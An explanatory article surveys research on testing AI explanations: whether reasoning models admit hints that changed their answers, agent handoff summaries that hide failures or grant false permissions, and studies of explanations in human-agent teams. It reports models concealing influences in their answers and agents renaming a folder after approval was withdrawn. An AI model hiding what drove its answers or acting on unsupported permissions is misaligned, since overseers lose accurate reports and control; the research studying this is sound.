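Researchers test a language model's stated reasons by deliberately introducing something that could change its answer. They give the model a multiple-choice question with a hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key, that points to a wrong answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, an accurate explanation should mention the hint.

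Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight models. When a hint had changed the answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. In 2025, an Anthropic team led by Chen found rates of only 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Three ways of classifying the same answers gave rates up to 13 percentage points apart.

Users often read only a model's final answer, not the reasoning it writes first. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the two in 10,506 cases where a model had given the wrong answer that a hint suggested.

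| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The answers did not mention the hint in two-thirds of cases. The share of cases where only the reasoning mentioned it ranged from 20% for Qwen3.5-27B to 95% for Step-3.5-Flash. When the hint was a professor's opinion, both the reasoning and the answer mentioned it 59% of the time, a relatively high share. When the hint was based on leaked or unauthorised information, only the reasoning mentioned it in 63% of cases.

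These figures come from a keyword search, which can count words such as "source" or "pattern" that appear in a long piece of reasoning for other reasons. A model can also mention a hint without admitting that the hint decided its answer. The reasoning is still worth reading. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mention such influences significantly more often than other models.

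The same test works for an agent. A tester can change one detail that shouldn't matter, such as the customer's name, and run the task several times with each version. If the agent's choices differ more between versions than between runs of the original, but its explanation never mentions the name, the explanation is incomplete.

### Check handoff notes against the record

When a long task reaches the limit of how much text a language model can take in at once, many agents replace most of the history with a summary and continue from it. Often nobody reads these summaries. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) cites an OpenAI report on two models in training. The report flagged instructions to hide failures or invent missing data in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of the other's.

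Chu compared two smaller models' summaries with a record of what the agent was allowed to do. In one set of new tasks, 1.2% of one model's summaries and 2.4% of the other's contained a restriction that the record didn't support. False permissions appeared in 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively. These rates are probably underestimates, because the AI readers that judged the summaries saw only those that a simple program had flagged. The program also raised many false alarms. Across three sets of tasks, the readers confirmed only 39 of its 289 flags for false permissions.

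In one case, a man approved renaming a folder and withdrew his approval two steps later, but the summary still described the approval as valid. The agent that continued from this summary renamed the folder in two of four runs. It never renamed the folder when Chu replaced the false statement with neutral filler.

Across two sets of such replays, removing false permissions cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. Agents that received the full history took no unauthorised actions. Chu decided to combine the two sets after seeing the results. The drop in a later set was smaller, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs. Removing false restrictions made no significant difference in the main planned test.

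Rewording one sentence in the agents' instructions prevented most of the false restrictions. Chu replaced "Some actions need approval" with a sentence stating that only actions named in the rules or the user's request need approval. On new tasks, false restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3% of summaries, and the agents still asked for necessary approvals about as often.

### Rank the measures of benefit

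The measures below run from weakest to strongest.

| Measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Whether people learned anything |
| Stated trust | Whether the agent deserves it, and whether people act on it |
| Predicting the agent's next action | Whether people can predict the rare states that matter, and know what to do in them |
| Correct takeovers | The time and attention that supervision takes |
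| Team results | Why the result changed, and accidents too rare to occur in the test |

Satisfaction is weak evidence because people can be satisfied with an explanation that has no useful content. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) found this in an experiment where an agent explained Social Security choices to people who knew little about them. Their satisfaction was only weakly related to their test scores. Gyevnar and Towers still recommend asking for people's opinions as well as measuring their behaviour, and people may well stop using a tool they dislike.

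Prediction tests need a group that gets no explanation as a baseline. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), participants predicted an agent's path twice. Both predictions were right for 86% of people who received the paper's own explanations, 63% of those who saw heat maps, and 55% of those who got no explanation. The heat map group was therefore only 8 percentage points above the baseline.

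Qian and Unhelkar (2022), in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, define a user's knowledge as the share of states in which she predicts the agent's action correctly:

K = (1/|S|) Σₛ 1[π_agent(s) = π_user(s)]

The term in square brackets is 1 when the two actions match and 0 when they don't, and |S| is the number of states. This measure gives an empty pavement the same weight as a dangerous crossing. If a robot goes straight on in 95% of states, a person who always predicts "straight on" scores 95% without knowing what it does at crossings, so important states need a separate score.

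A takeover test should count the failures people didn't prevent and the times they intervened unnecessarily. It should also separate failures where the agent seemed unsure from those where it seemed confident. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with 272 people, most of whom had an AI adviser while guessing whether someone earned more than $80,000. The adviser was wrong in 8 of 40 cases, and its stated confidence was misleadingly high in half of these. Participants were better at judging when to follow the advice if they saw the adviser's confidence or its accuracy for similar people. Because the adviser dealt with separate cases, the study doesn't show how people would supervise an agent that acts continuously.

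### When people work with the agent

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) tested understanding and teamwork separately in the game Minecraft. The agent collected and prepared materials, and the person built a house. The explanation was either a short phrase giving the agent's current status or the full decision tree that controlled it. Both were accurate because the researchers had written the agent's policy as a decision tree.

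In the first experiment, 48 people watched recorded play and answered questions about it. Both explanations helped them understand the agent's decisions, but only the tree significantly improved their predictions of what it would do next.

The second experiment had 30 people build the house with the agent three times, once with each explanation and once with none. The 13 novices finished significantly faster with the short phrase than with no explanation or with the tree. The 17 experts were slower with explanations, and slower still when the display also showed what the agent thought they were doing. But participants as a whole rated the agent with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the agent that gave no explanation.

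Reading the tree probably took the experts more time than it saved, since they already knew how to build. The researchers divided people into novices and experts after seeing how fast they built alone, so a new study should confirm the division. Even the novices had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours.

Some of the same researchers later tested whether people would benefit from being able to change the agent. Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, had 50 people play Overcooked in two kitchens, four times in each. There were ten people in each of five groups:

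- one edited the agent's decision tree between games
- one saw the tree after the agent had retrained itself
- one saw a fixed tree
- one played with the same fixed agent but never saw its tree
- one played with a neural network that gave no explanation.

Comparing the two fixed-tree groups isolates the effect of the explanation, and seeing the tree gave no measurable benefit. In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, editing the tree improved results over both fixed-tree groups. In the other kitchen, where players had to pass each other ingredients, the neural-network group did better than all four tree-based groups.

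The network was already the stronger player in simulation, so its success shows that a better agent can matter more than a better explanation, not that explanations are harmful. People who knew decision trees well improved more in the optional-cooperation kitchen, so an editing tool may mostly help people with technical experience.

*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) paired 38 Overcooked players with a trained agent. Fourteen players read messages announcing the agent's current subtask, such as fetching an onion, ten heard them, and fourteen got no messages. The average score was 114 with messages and 125 without, but the difference was not significant. Scores rose by 9.3 points per game with messages and 4.6 without, which was also not a significant difference (p = 0.087).

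Spoken messages significantly weakened players' bond with the agent. Players who heard them rated the bond 3.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.3 for those who read the messages and 4.7 for those who had none. One player who read the messages noticed that the agent kept announcing one thing and then doing another.

The agent chose its subtask again at every time step, ten times a second, so a message could be true when sent but out of date before the player could act on it. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that speech made these changes of plan hard to ignore and made the agent sound more committed than it was. Some people in the text group didn't notice the messages until later games. A useful accuracy test would measure how often an announced intention still holds several seconds later.

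### Common faults in these experiments

Some studies compare a summary only with no summary or with an obviously poor one, such as clips from the start of a game. Without a group that watches random clips, readers can't tell whether careful selection helped or people just benefited from watching the agent.

A test can also miss an effect if the agents are so unequal that random clips are enough to tell them apart, as with the best and worst Pacman players. A useful test needs agents with similar average results but different weaknesses, which is also when a buyer most needs help choosing.

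Simple games and tasks can make an explanation look easier to use than it would be in real work. In the *ReShap* study, 50 people used a decision tree to work out four actions in Ms. Pac-Man. The tree used numbered features with no stated meaning, so people could get every answer right by comparing numbers, without understanding the agent or the game.

Small samples make it hard to interpret a nonsignificant difference. With 38 participants, Fernandes and Sardinha had an 80% chance of detecting a score difference of 0.86 standard deviations. They observed a difference of 0.51, which would take two groups of about 60 people to detect reliably.

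Many studies also leave out the time and effort it takes to use an explanation. Paleja and colleagues didn't limit the time for editing the decision tree, so the game scores don't account for that work. Recording time can reveal a benefit that doesn't show up in final scores. Qian and Unhelkar found that interactive teaching helped people form an accurate mental model of an agent faster than non-interactive methods did.

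### A protocol for choosing between two agents

Suppose a supervisor has to choose between robots A and B for a district with busy crossings. Both complete about the same share of deliveries. She wants to know whether clips selected by an importance score would help people choose the better robot and supervise it well. The test could run as follows:

1. Define "better" in advance, then run both robots in a simulator until one is clearly ahead. Here a delivery earns 1 point and a failure that nobody prevents costs 10.
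2. Test the importance score for false alarms and missed states. Fix it before involving people if it misses too many dangers.
3. Randomly assign participants to three groups. Everyone sees the same performance figures. One group sees nothing else, another also sees ten random clips of each robot, and the third sees ten selected clips of each. All clips have the same length and a neutral label, because a label such as "critical moments" could itself raise trust.
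4. Ask each participant to choose a robot and predict its actions in 20 new situations, half of them important.
5. Have everyone supervise both robots in simulated shifts, whichever one they chose. Each shift includes ten situations in which the robot will fail without help.
6. Record failures caught, needless takeovers, points, viewing time and workload. Ask about trust and satisfaction last, so that the questions don't influence what people do.

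The main outcomes are the share of people who choose the better robot and the number of failures they catch. If each person makes one choice, reliably detecting a rise in that share from 60% to 75% takes about 150 people per group. A company with only a dozen supervisors could run a pilot with its own staff and recruit other people for the full test.

Suppose a shift allows 60 deliveries, each needless takeover costs one delivery, and the two groups that saw clips produce these averages:

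| Outcome | Random clips | Selected clips |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the better robot | 66% | 68% |
| Failures caught, out of 10 | 6.8 | 5.4 |
| Needless takeovers | 9 | 5 |
| Points per shift | 19 | 9 |
| Stated trust, out of 7 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

With 150 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in choices runs from about −9 to +13 percentage points. This result is inconclusive, and the selected clips might still help people choose.

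People caught fewer failures with the selected clips, which counts against the clips if the confidence interval for the drop excludes zero. People trusted the robots more and interrupted them less, which saved four deliveries per shift but let through 1.4 more failures. The supervisor shouldn't use these clips to prepare people for the job. She could add clips of the failures that people missed, then test the new summary on different people and situations.
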